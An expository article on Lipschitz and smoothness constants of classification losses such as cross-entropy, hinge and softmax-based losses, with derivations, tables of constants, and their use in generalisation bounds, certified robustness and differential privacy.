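# Lipschitz constants of classification losses: generalisation bounds and certified robustness

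## What is the Lipschitz constant of a classification loss?

A classification loss assigns a penalty to a classifier's output on one example. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The loss's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which the penalty can change as the output changes. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who first wrote down a condition of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Machine learning researchers use the constant to bound how much a small change in the input can raise the loss. It also appears in many bounds on how much worse a trained classifier does on new data than on its training data.

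### Scores, margins and losses

A classifier for $K$ classes takes an input $x$, say an image, and computes a vector $z$ of $K$ real numbers called scores (or logits), one per class. The class with the largest score is the prediction. If $y$ is the true class, the margin is

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j ,$$

the definition that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use. A positive margin means a correct prediction. With scores (4, 1, −2) and the first class true, the margin is 3.

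The zero-one loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over a test set is the error rate. It is the quantity most people want to lower, but it is flat almost everywhere, and a training method that follows gradients gets no direction from it. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, an easier function that stands in for the zero-one loss. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, is zero once the margin reaches 1 and grows in a straight line below that. Cross-entropy first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and then takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

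$$\ell(z, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

For the scores above, softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin $m$ and becomes the binary logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

### The definition, and why the zero-one loss has no constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

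$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L \, \|u - v\|$$

holds for every pair of points $u$ and $v$. If no finite $L$ works, the function is not Lipschitz.

The zero-one loss is not Lipschitz in the scores. Take two classes, let the first be the true one, and compare the scores $(\varepsilon, 0)$ with $(-\varepsilon, 0)$. The scores differ by $2\varepsilon$ and the loss jumps from 0 to 1, so $L$ would have to be at least $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The predicted class is not Lipschitz either. Brau and colleagues point out that every Lipschitz function is continuous, so no classifier whose prediction ever changes can be Lipschitz in the strict sense. In papers, a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz. Drawing conclusions about errors from the Lipschitz constant of a surrogate loss therefore takes a further argument, usually one based on the margin.

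For a differentiable function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound on the absolute value of the slope. The binary logistic loss has slope $-1/(1+e^{m})$ at margin $m$. The absolute value is 0.12 at margin 2, 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.98 at margin −4. It approaches 1 as the margin falls but never reaches it, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The hinge loss has slope −1 below margin 1 and 0 above it, so its constant is also 1. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a constant of 1 for both losses.

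The constant of 1 is global, meaning that it covers all margins. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines a local constant by the same ratio, with the two points confined to a chosen set. Suppose a disturbance lowers an example's margin from 2 to 1. The global constant bounds the rise in loss at 1, while the local constant over margins between 1 and 2 bounds it at 0.27. The actual rise is 0.19. A global constant is convenient because it applies to unseen inputs, but it is close to the loss's slope only for badly misclassified examples, and at margin 2 it overstates the slope by a factor of about eight.

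### Four constants that share a name

A loss depends on scores, the scores depend on the input and the network's parameters, and papers use "the Lipschitz constant" for any of these dependencies. Logistic regression is simple enough to show all of them exactly. It computes a single score $w \cdot x$ from the input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ (the other class has score 0), then applies the binary logistic loss. Let $R$ be the length of the longest input.

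| What changes | What reacts | Name used here | Value for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores | loss | loss constant | 1 |
| input | scores | network constant | $\lVert w \rVert$ |
| input | loss | constant of the loss in the input | $\lVert w \rVert$ |
| parameters | loss | constant of the loss in the parameters | $R$ |

The loss constant depends only on the loss formula, whereas the network constant depends on the trained weights. Work on perturbed inputs needs the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input, and work on optimisation needs the constant with respect to the parameters. For instance, *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) derives a value of $\sqrt{2}R$ for multi-class cross-entropy on a linear model, which bounds how fast the loss can change as training updates the parameters, with the data fixed. Privacy researchers also use a bound on the gradient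 with respect to the parameters to calculate how much noise they must add to hide any one training example.

The constant 1 in the first row of the table applies when the loss is a function of one score. If both classes have a free score, the same loss has constant $\sqrt{2}$, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount changes the margin by $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the step.

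The first three constants obey a simple rule. Write $\lambda$ for the loss constant, $\Lambda$ for the network constant and $g(x)$ for the scores. Then for any two inputs,

$$|\ell(g(x'), y) - \ell(g(x), y)| \;\le\; \lambda \, \|g(x') - g(x)\| \;\le\; \lambda \Lambda \, \|x' - x\| .$$

The first step uses the definition for the loss and the second uses it for the network. So the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input is at most the loss's constant with respect to the network's output times the network's constant. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) applies this to an adversary who can move every input by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. The average loss under attack exceeds the average loss without the attack by at most $\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon$. With a loss constant of 1, a network constant of 5 and perturbations of size 0.1, the increase is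 at most 0.5.

The product of the loss's and the network's Lipschitz constants is exact only if the loss is steepest at the same place, and in the same direction, where the network is steepest. Linear models come close to this. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) studies the analogous product for the parameters and finds that, for a linear model with cross-entropy, the norm of the overall gradient equals the norm of the loss's gradient times the norm of the model's derivative, at every parameter setting and every sample. For a nonlinear network, the loss and the network can be steepest in different places. Suppose the network's score changes quickly only where the true class already leads by 5, and hardly at all elsewhere. The logistic loss has slope 0.007 there, so the product is too large by a factor of about 150. The gap can be this large only if the labels are fixed.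 At any score, one of the two possible labels gives the logistic loss a slope of at least one half, so a constant that must hold for both labels is at least half the product.

### The constant depends on the norm

The definition measures distances, and there are several ways to do that. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is ordinary length, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest single change. For a smooth function with one output, Jordan and Dimakis state the general formula:

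$$L = \sup_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_{*}, \qquad \|g\|_{*} = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} g \cdot v .$$

The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient. A small step $v$ changes the function by about $\nabla f \cdot v$, and the dual norm of $\nabla f$ is the largest value of this product over all steps $v$ of size 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other.

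The score $w \cdot x$ with $w = (3, 4)$ has Lipschitz constant 5 when changes to the input are measured in the Euclidean norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each coordinate may move by 1, so the worst step is $(1, 1)$ and the constant is 7. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the score changes most when only the second coordinate moves, and the constant is 4. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) works out the case where a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The steepest slope of that function is 1/4, so the three constants become 1.25, 1.75 and 1.

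These differences are small in two dimensions, but they grow with the size of the input. A score that puts equal weight on each of the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image has an $\ell_\infty$ constant 28 times its Euclidean one. A constant is therefore incomplete unless its norms are stated. The composition rule also requires both factors to measure the scores in the same norm. Cisse and colleagues give cross-entropy a loss constant of at most $\sqrt{2}$ in the Euclidean norm and at most 2 in $\ell_\infty$, and multiplying $\sqrt{2}$ by a network constant computed in $\ell_\infty$ would give a bound that the loss can violate. The norm on the parameters matters too. For multi-class logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) gives a constant of 2, against the $\sqrt{2}$ quoted earlier. Both are correct, because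 the larger value is for a norm that measures a weight matrix by its longest row.

The gradient formula requires a convex domain, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A function equal to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and equal to 1 on the interval from 1.1 to 2 has zero gradient everywhere, yet its Lipschitz constant is 10. The formula also assumes that the gradient exists, which it does not for the hinge loss at margin 1 or for many networks at their kinks. Jordan and Dimakis extend the formula to such functions, and to functions with several outputs, by including the limits of the derivatives at nearby smooth points.

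### Why the network constant is hard to compute

A formula gives the loss constant directly, but the network constant is hard to compute, even for small networks. Many networks alternate linear layers with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. At any input, each hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same. Finding the network constant means finding the reachable pattern whose linear map stretches vectors most, and $n$ hidden units allow up to $2^n$ patterns.

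Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks in the Euclidean norm, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. For the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, Jordan and Dimakis showed, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of exact computation to every $\ell_p$ norm, and shows that for three-layer networks approximation within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that exact computation in the Euclidean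 norm remains hard even if the network is restricted to convex functions. Approximation is possible for these networks, but takes time that grows like $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ for relative accuracy $\varepsilon$ and input dimension $d$. At 10% accuracy that is $21^d$, which is far too slow for images.

In practice, people instead use the composition rule to compute an upper bound. The Euclidean constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most by which the layer's matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU has constant 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's constant. This bound is easy to compute but loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, if a first linear layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and a second does the reverse, the product of the norms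 is 4, although the two layers together leave every vector unchanged and so have constant 1.

Scaman and Virmaux measured the looseness on networks with two-dimensional inputs and 20 units per layer, where a grid search comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
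| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From four layers to ten, the true constant grows less than threefold, while the bound grows almost 600-fold. The paper's refined method, which accounts for how neighbouring layers line up, lowers the ten-layer bound to 2,463. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 36 million.

In a convolutional network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained without controlling its Lipschitz constant, nearly all of the looseness in their bound came from how they calculated it, rather than from using a global constant instead of a local one. The computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant, which was only 1.13 times their estimate of the local one. Both estimates come from the largest gradients they could find, so the true constants may be somewhat larger.

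Another remedy is to build the network so that its constant does not have to be estimated. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, then by the composition rule so does the whole network, however deep it is. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. Cisse and colleagues approximated this with a training step that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. Many later designs impose the limit exactly by restricting which weights a layer can have. As a function of the input, the loss then has a constant no larger than the loss constant. Some architectures do not allow this in their usual form. Brau and colleagues explain that the standard attention layer, the core of the transformer, multiplies the input by quantities that depend on the input, and its derivative has no upper limit. An ordinary transformer therefore has no global network constant unless its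 inputs are restricted or the layer is modified.

A margin of a given size guarantees more robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant is small. In an example from the same tutorial, a standard network (ResNet-56) has a margin of 10.2 on one test image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance. The same limit makes large margins harder for the network to reach, and whether it reaches them depends a good deal on the training loss.

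### Smoothness and the generalisation gap

A function's Lipschitz constant limits its slope, and its smoothness constant, which is the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, limits how quickly the slope can change. For the binary logistic loss as a function of the margin, the smoothness constant is 1/4, the largest value of the second derivative, which occurs at margin 0. Luo and colleagues confirm the constant 1/4 for the logistic function, for which earlier literature had used 1. A loss can have either constant without the other. The hinge loss is Lipschitz but has no smoothness constant, because its slope jumps at margin 1. The squared loss $(1-m)^2$ has smoothness constant 2 but no Lipschitz constant over all margins, because its slope grows without limit.

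The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. A Lipschitz constant helps bound this gap because, if a new input is within $\gamma$ of a training input with the same label, their losses differ by at most $\lambda\Lambda\gamma$. Cisse and colleagues quote a bound of this form, with a second term for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. That term shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but it increases with the number of balls of radius $\gamma/2$ needed to cover the input space, which is exponential in the input's dimension. For images, the bound is therefore a reason to keep $\lambda\Lambda$ small, but it does not give a usable estimate of the gap.

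## How large are the constants of the common multi-class losses?

The loss constant is computed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. In the Euclidean norm, it is the gradient's largest possible length, and in the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), it is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Most multi-class losses depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and the gradient's entries sum to zero. These losses also never increase when the true class's score rises, and never decrease when a rival's score rises. If the gradient's entry for the true class is $-a$, the rivals' entries are therefore non-negative and add up to $a$, so the sum of absolute values is $2a$. The Euclidean length is $\sqrt{2}\,a$ if a single rival accounts for all of $a$, and it falls to $a\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$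 if all $K-1$ rivals share it equally.

The table lists the constants for $K$ classes, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. The last column gives the Euclidean constant for ten classes.

| Loss | Formula | Euclidean | Maximum norm | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cross-entropy at temperature $T$ | cross-entropy of $z/T$ | $\sqrt{2}/T$ | $2/T$ | $1.41/T$ |
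| Crammer-Singer hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Top-$k$ hinge | hinge averaged over the $k$ strongest rivals | $\sqrt{1+1/k}$ | 2 | 1.10 ($k=5$) |
| Weston-Watkins hinge | $\sum_{j\neq y}\max(0, 1+z_j-z_y)$ | $\sqrt{K(K-1)}$ | $2(K-1)$ | 9.49 |
| One-versus-rest logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z_y})+\sum_{j\neq y}\log(1+e^{z_j})$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | $K$ | 3.16 |
| Summed sigmoid | $\sum_{j\neq y}\sigma(z_j-z_y)$ | $\sqrt{K(K-1)}/4$ | $(K-1)/2$ | 2.37 |
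| Unhinged | $-z_y+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$ | $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$ | $2(K-1)/K$ | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error on probabilities | $1-p_y$ | $\sqrt{2}/4$ | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q=0.7$ | $(1-p_y^q)/q$ | about 0.45 | about 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Square loss | $\frac12\lVert z-e_y\rVert^2$ | none | none | none |

Doubling a loss doubles its constant without changing which classifier minimises it, so comparing the sensitivity of losses fairly by their constants requires rescaling the losses first.

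### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the softmax probability $p_j$. The term $-z_y$ contributes another $-1$ for the true class. Together,

$$\nabla_z \ell = p - e_y ,$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Here $a = 1-p_y$, the total probability that the classifier gives to the wrong classes. This can come as close to 1 as one likes, so the constants are $\sqrt{2}$ and 2. Softmax never returns an exact 0 or 1, so the gradient stays below both values at every finite score vector.

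If three classes have scores (2, 1, 0) and the first is the true one, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Its length is 0.42 and the sum of its absolute entries is 0.67, each at most about a third of the corresponding constant. If the third class were the true one, the gradient would be (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), with length 1.15 and absolute sum 1.82.

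The Euclidean constant is close to the actual slope only if the classifier puts nearly all its probability on a single wrong class. With scores (0, 10, 0) and the first class true, the gradient has length 1.414. With ten classes, a score of 0 for the true class and 10 for each of the nine wrong classes, the true class again gets almost no probability, but the length is only 1.05. The absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to almost exactly 2 in both cases. This sum is the slope in the maximum norm, where one step can raise the scores of all nine wrong classes at once, so the slope doesn't depend on how those classes divide the probability.

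For an example classified correctly with high confidence, the gradient's length is far below either constant. It is at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p_y)$, which is about 0.014 when $p_y = 0.99$.

### Which published values for cross-entropy are tight?

Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, derive $\sqrt{2}$ by splitting the squared length of $p - e_y$ into two parts. The true class contributes $(1-p_y)^2$, which is at most 1, and the other classes contribute the squares of their probabilities, which sum to at most 1, so the total is at most 2. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gets the same value from the fact that $p$ and $e_y$ are both probability vectors, which are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The example with scores (0, 10, 0) shows that the constant cannot be smaller.

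In *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017) state a constant of 2 for both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. This is tight for the maximum norm but 41% too large for the Euclidean norm. The largest change in a single score never exceeds the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a constant for the maximum norm is always valid for the Euclidean norm, though often larger than necessary.

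The reverse conversion, from a Euclidean constant to a maximum-norm one, is looser. The Euclidean length of a change in the scores can be $\sqrt{K}$ times the largest single change, so a Euclidean constant of $\sqrt{2}$ becomes a maximum-norm constant of $\sqrt{2K}$. For 1,000 classes that is 44.7, but the true value is 2. This is why Lei and colleagues work directly with the maximum norm in some of their generalisation bounds.

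Béthune and colleagues train networks with differential privacy, which masks the influence of each training example by adding noise in proportion to the largest gradient that an example could produce. Their method bounds that gradient by multiplying the loss constant by the constants of the layers, working backwards from the output. Using a loss constant of 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ would therefore require 41% more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

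Béthune and colleagues assume one-hot labels and leave out label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. The argument from distances also covers smoothed labels, because for any target probability vector $t$ the gradient is $p - t$, whose length is at most $\sqrt{2}$. For ten classes, with a target of 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each other class, the constant drops slightly, to 1.345. But when a classifier gives the true class a probability of almost 1, the gradient has length 0.095 instead of almost 0, because the smoothed target penalises overconfidence.

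The constant can be larger when the target does not have to sum to 1. If each entry of $t$ can be anything between 0 and 1, and $s$ is their sum, the gradient of $-\sum_j t_j \log p_j$ is $s\,p - t$. Each of its $K$ entries has size at most $K$, so $K\sqrt{K}$ (often written $n\sqrt{n}$) is a valid constant. The exact maximum is $\sqrt{K(K-1)}$, reached when the target is 1 for all classes but one and the classifier puts all its probability on the remaining class. For ten classes, the simple bound is 31.6 and the exact value is 9.5. Neither value applies to ordinary classification, where the target is a probability vector and the constant is at most $\sqrt{2}$.

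### The Lipschitz constant of softmax and the curvature of cross-entropy

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which bounds how fast the probabilities change with the scores. This is the smoothness constant of cross-entropy, not its Lipschitz constant. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $p - e_y$, and $e_y$ is fixed by the label, so the gradient changes exactly as much as the probabilities do.

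Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves the value for every $\ell_r$ norm with $r \ge 1$. The proof starts from the matrix of derivatives of softmax,

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top},$$

which has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to

$$p_i(1-p_i) + p_i\sum_{j\neq i}p_j = 2p_i(1-p_i) \le \tfrac12 ,$$

with equality at $p_i = 1/2$. The largest row sum of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector in the maximum norm, and the largest column sum plays the same role in the $\ell_1$ norm. Since $J$ is symmetric, the two are equal, and neither exceeds 1/2. For the norms in between, Nair uses the interpolation inequality

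$$\|J\|_r \le \|J\|_1^{1/r}\,\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/r},$$

whose right-hand side is again at most 1/2.

Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 cannot be improved. In the $\ell_1$ and maximum norms, softmax reaches this value, for instance when one of the $K$ scores is $\ln(K-1)$ and the others are 0, which gives one class a probability of 1/2. In the Euclidean norm with more than two classes, softmax only approaches it, as the probabilities of two classes both approach 1/2. Nair checks this with ten scores, two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20, where a small step changes the probabilities by at most 0.49999995 times its length.

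Much of the earlier literature assumed that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is valid but twice the smallest valid value, 1/2. Nair cites one paper that gave 1/4, which is too small. Randomly perturbing the scores of a ResNet-50 image classifier on 25,000 images produced ratios of output change to score change well below 1/2. For the attention scores in the language model GPT-2, which also pass through softmax, the ratio reached 0.4999.

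A shorter argument gives the same constant for the Euclidean norm. Along a step $v$, the curvature $v^{\top}Jv$ is the variance of the entries of $v$ when entry $j$ has probability $p_j$. The entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, and numbers within a range $w$ have a variance of at most $w^2/4$, which is 1/2 here. In the maximum norm, the entries can range from −1 to 1, so the curvature can reach 1, which is the smoothness constant for that norm. Nair's constant is 1/2 because Nair also measures the change in the probabilities in the maximum norm, whereas smoothness requires measuring changes of the gradient in the dual norm.

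The value 1/4 also appears in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, which wrongly gives it as an upper bound on the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix of cross-entropy. With two equally likely classes, the matrix has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it, so the vector (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2. The largest possible diagonal entry is 1/4, which therefore bounds the curvature when only one score changes. It is also the smoothness constant of the binary logistic loss as a function of the margin. This is consistent with the eigenvalue of 1/2, because a step of length 1 in the scores can change the margin by $\sqrt{2}$, which doubles the curvature.

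The difference affects any bound that contains the smoothness constant. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) derives generalisation bounds that use both the Lipschitz and the smoothness constant of the loss. Two terms in its bound for linear classifiers are proportional to the smoothness constant, so using 1/4 instead of 1/2 would make them half as large as the proof allows.

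The smoothness constant $\beta$ also gives a much tighter bound for small changes. A change $d$ of the scores raises the loss by at most $\nabla\ell\cdot d + \frac{\beta}{2}\|d\|^2$. For the scores (2, 1, 0) again, with the first class true and a step of length 0.5 along the gradient, the Lipschitz constant alone allows a rise of 0.71. The gradient and the smoothness constant together allow $0.42 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.27$, and the actual rise is 0.26. For large steps the Lipschitz bound is tighter, because it grows only linearly with the step length while the smoothness bound grows quadratically.

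### Temperature

A temperature $T$ divides the scores before softmax. By the chain rule, the loss's gradient is then $(p^{(T)} - e_y)/T$, where $p^{(T)}$ is the softmax of $z/T$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $\sqrt{2}/T$, as Béthune and colleagues list. Differentiating again gives another factor of $1/T$, so the smoothness constant is $1/(2T^2)$.

Much of the drop in a loss's sensitivity at high temperature is only a change of scale. Multiplying the loss by $T$ cancels the factor in front of the gradient and leaves $p^{(T)} - e_y$, whose length again has least upper bound $\sqrt{2}$. Béthune and colleagues note that the software library deel-lip uses this rescaled form by default because it makes the learning rate easier to tune. Temperature still changes the curvature. The smoothness constant of the rescaled loss is $1/(2T)$, which matches Nair's Lipschitz constant for softmax at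 temperature $T$. Nair confirmed the scaling on the action probabilities of a reinforcement-learning agent with two possible actions. At a temperature of 0.25, where the theory gives 2, the largest measured ratio was 1.9996.

| $T$ | Constant before rescaling | Constant after multiplying by $T$ | Smoothness constant after multiplying by $T$ | Gradient length at (2, 1, 0) after multiplying by $T$ |
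|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The last column shows the effect of the lower curvature. At $T = 0.1$, a one-point lead over the nearest rival makes the loss almost flat, so the example has almost no influence on training. At $T = 10$, the same example still has a gradient of length 0.78, so training continues to widen the lead. Temperature therefore determines how large the margin must be before increasing it further barely reduces the loss, an effect that the Lipschitz constant of the rescaled loss does not reflect.

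The two extremes are familiar losses. As $T$ falls towards zero, the rescaled loss approaches $\max(0, -m)$, which is zero for every correct prediction and rises with slope 1 as the margin falls below zero. As $T$ grows, the rescaled loss (minus the constant $T\log K$) approaches $-z_y + \frac1K\sum_k z_k$. This is the unhinged loss, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues study for training on data with wrong labels. It is linear, so its smoothness constant is zero and its gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient's entries are $-(K-1)/K$ for the true class and $1/K$ for each rival, and its length is $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$. For three classes the length is 0.82, which the last column of the table would approach at higher temperatures.

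### Hinge losses

The Crammer-Singer hinge, $\max(0, 1-m)$, penalises only the strongest rival. When the margin is below 1 and a single rival scores highest, the gradient is −1 for the true class, +1 for that rival and 0 for the rest, so its Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{2}$ and its $\ell_1$ norm is 2. Cross-entropy only approaches these values. The hinge's gradient is as large at margin 0.9 as at margin −10. Ties between rivals create kinks but do not raise the constant, because the hinge is the maximum of several functions that each have constant $\sqrt{2}$ or 0.

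The same calculation applies to every loss that depends only on the margin. The margin has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{2}$ in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm, so a function of the margin with slope at most $L$ has constants of at most $\sqrt{2}L$ and $2L$. Lei and colleagues give $2L$ for both norms, a bound that is again tight only in the maximum norm.

Lei and colleagues also treat the top-$k$ hinge, for tasks where a classifier may name $k$ candidates. This loss averages the hinge terms of the $k$ highest-scoring wrong classes, then sets a negative average to zero. When all $k$ classes contribute, the gradient is −1 for the true class and $1/k$ for each of them, so its Euclidean length is $\sqrt{1+1/k}$. Lei and colleagues bound the effect of the true class separately from that of the other scores, and the two parts add up to $1 + 1/\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 5$, the exact constant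 is 1.10 and their bound is 1.45. In the maximum norm, the constant is 2 for every $k$, because a single step can raise the scores of all $k$ wrong classes together.

The Weston-Watkins hinge sums a term for every rival class instead of taking only the largest. If all $K-1$ terms are active, the gradient has entry $-(K-1)$ for the true class and $+1$ for each rival. Its Euclidean length is $\sqrt{(K-1)^2 + (K-1)} = \sqrt{K(K-1)}$, and its absolute entries sum to $2(K-1)$. For the scores (2, 1, 0), the loss is zero if the first class is the true one. If the third class is the true one, both rivals are active and the gradient is (1, 1, −2), with length $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

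Lei and colleagues give constants of $K + \sqrt{K}$ and $2K$ for this loss. The first is their Euclidean constant, which is 13.2 for ten classes, where the exact value is 9.5, and 1,032 for 1,000 classes, where the exact value is 999.5. The relative gap shrinks as $K$ grows because almost all of the constant comes from the true class's entry. Lei and colleagues treat this entry separately, which gives their generalisation bounds a better dependence on $K$ than the single constant would.

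The growth with $K$ comes partly from the convention of summing over the $K-1$ incorrect classes. Averaging instead reduces the constant from $\sqrt{K(K-1)}$ to $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$, which for ten classes is 1.05, lower than the Crammer-Singer hinge's constant. Anyone using a constant from a paper therefore needs to check whether the code sums or averages.

Restricting the scores can also lower a constant. Lei and colleagues cover a loss due to Lee and co-workers, $\sum_{j\neq y}\max(0, 1+z_j)$, which requires the scores to sum to zero. If $s$ rivals are active, the gradient has $s$ ones and zeros elsewhere. Since every step must keep the sum at zero, only the part of the gradient left after subtracting its mean entry $s/K$ matters, and its length is $\sqrt{s(K-s)/K}$. For an even number of classes, the largest value is $\sqrt{K}/2$, reached when half the classes are active. Lei and colleagues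 give $\sqrt{K}$, which comes from ignoring the restriction on steps and rounding up slightly. For ten classes, the restricted constant is 1.58 and theirs is 3.16.

### Losses that treat classes or pairs separately

One-versus-rest logistic loss treats a $K$-class problem as $K$ yes-or-no questions, each with its own binary logistic loss. It does not depend on score differences alone, so its gradient need not sum to zero. The gradient's entry is $-\sigma(-z_y)$ for the true class and $\sigma(z_j)$ for rival $j$. Each entry is smaller than 1 in size, so the gradient's length stays below $\sqrt{K}$ and its absolute sum below $K$. Both approach these limits when the true class has a very low score and all the others have very high scores. In the more usual kind of error, one rival's score is very high and the remaining scores are very low, and the gradient has length about $\sqrt{2}$, as with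 cross-entropy. Each binary loss depends on only one score, so the smoothness constant is 1/4 for any $K$, half that of cross-entropy.

Béthune and colleagues list a "multiclass hinge" with constant 1, which is easy to confuse with the Crammer-Singer hinge, whose constant is $\sqrt{2}$. Their version computes a separate hinge term for each class and leaves the terms as a vector. Each term depends only on its own class's score, with slope at most 1, so the map from scores to this vector has constant 1. Training requires combining these terms into a single number. With labels of +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, the sum of the terms has constant $\sqrt{K}$ and the average has constant $1/\sqrt{K}$.

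The summed sigmoid loss, $\sum_{j\neq y}\sigma(z_j - z_y)$, compares the true class with each rival, as the Weston-Watkins hinge does, but each comparison adds at most 1. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, which it reaches at zero, so the constants are $\sqrt{K(K-1)}/4$ and $(K-1)/2$, a quarter of the Weston-Watkins ones. The loss is steepest when all scores are equal, where it reaches these constants, and almost flat when the classifier is confidently wrong, where cross-entropy and the hinges have their largest gradients.

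### Losses built on the true class's probability

Several losses are functions $\varphi(p_y)$ of the probability that softmax gives the true class. The gradient of $p_y$ with respect to the scores is $p_y(e_y - p)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\|\nabla_z\,\varphi(p_y)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\;|\varphi'(p_y)|\;p_y\,(1-p_y),$$

and the left side comes arbitrarily close to the right side when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability. In the maximum norm, 2 replaces $\sqrt{2}$ and the formula is exact. For cross-entropy, $|\varphi'| = 1/p_y$ cancels the factor $p_y$ and leaves $\sqrt{2}(1-p_y)$, as before.

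The mean absolute error on probabilities is $1-p_y$. Its slope in $p_y$ has absolute value 1, so the bound is $\sqrt{2}\,p_y(1-p_y)$, which reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.35$ at $p_y = 1/2$. If the loss is instead defined as the sum over all classes of the absolute differences between $p$ and the one-hot label, it equals $2(1-p_y)$, which doubles the constant.

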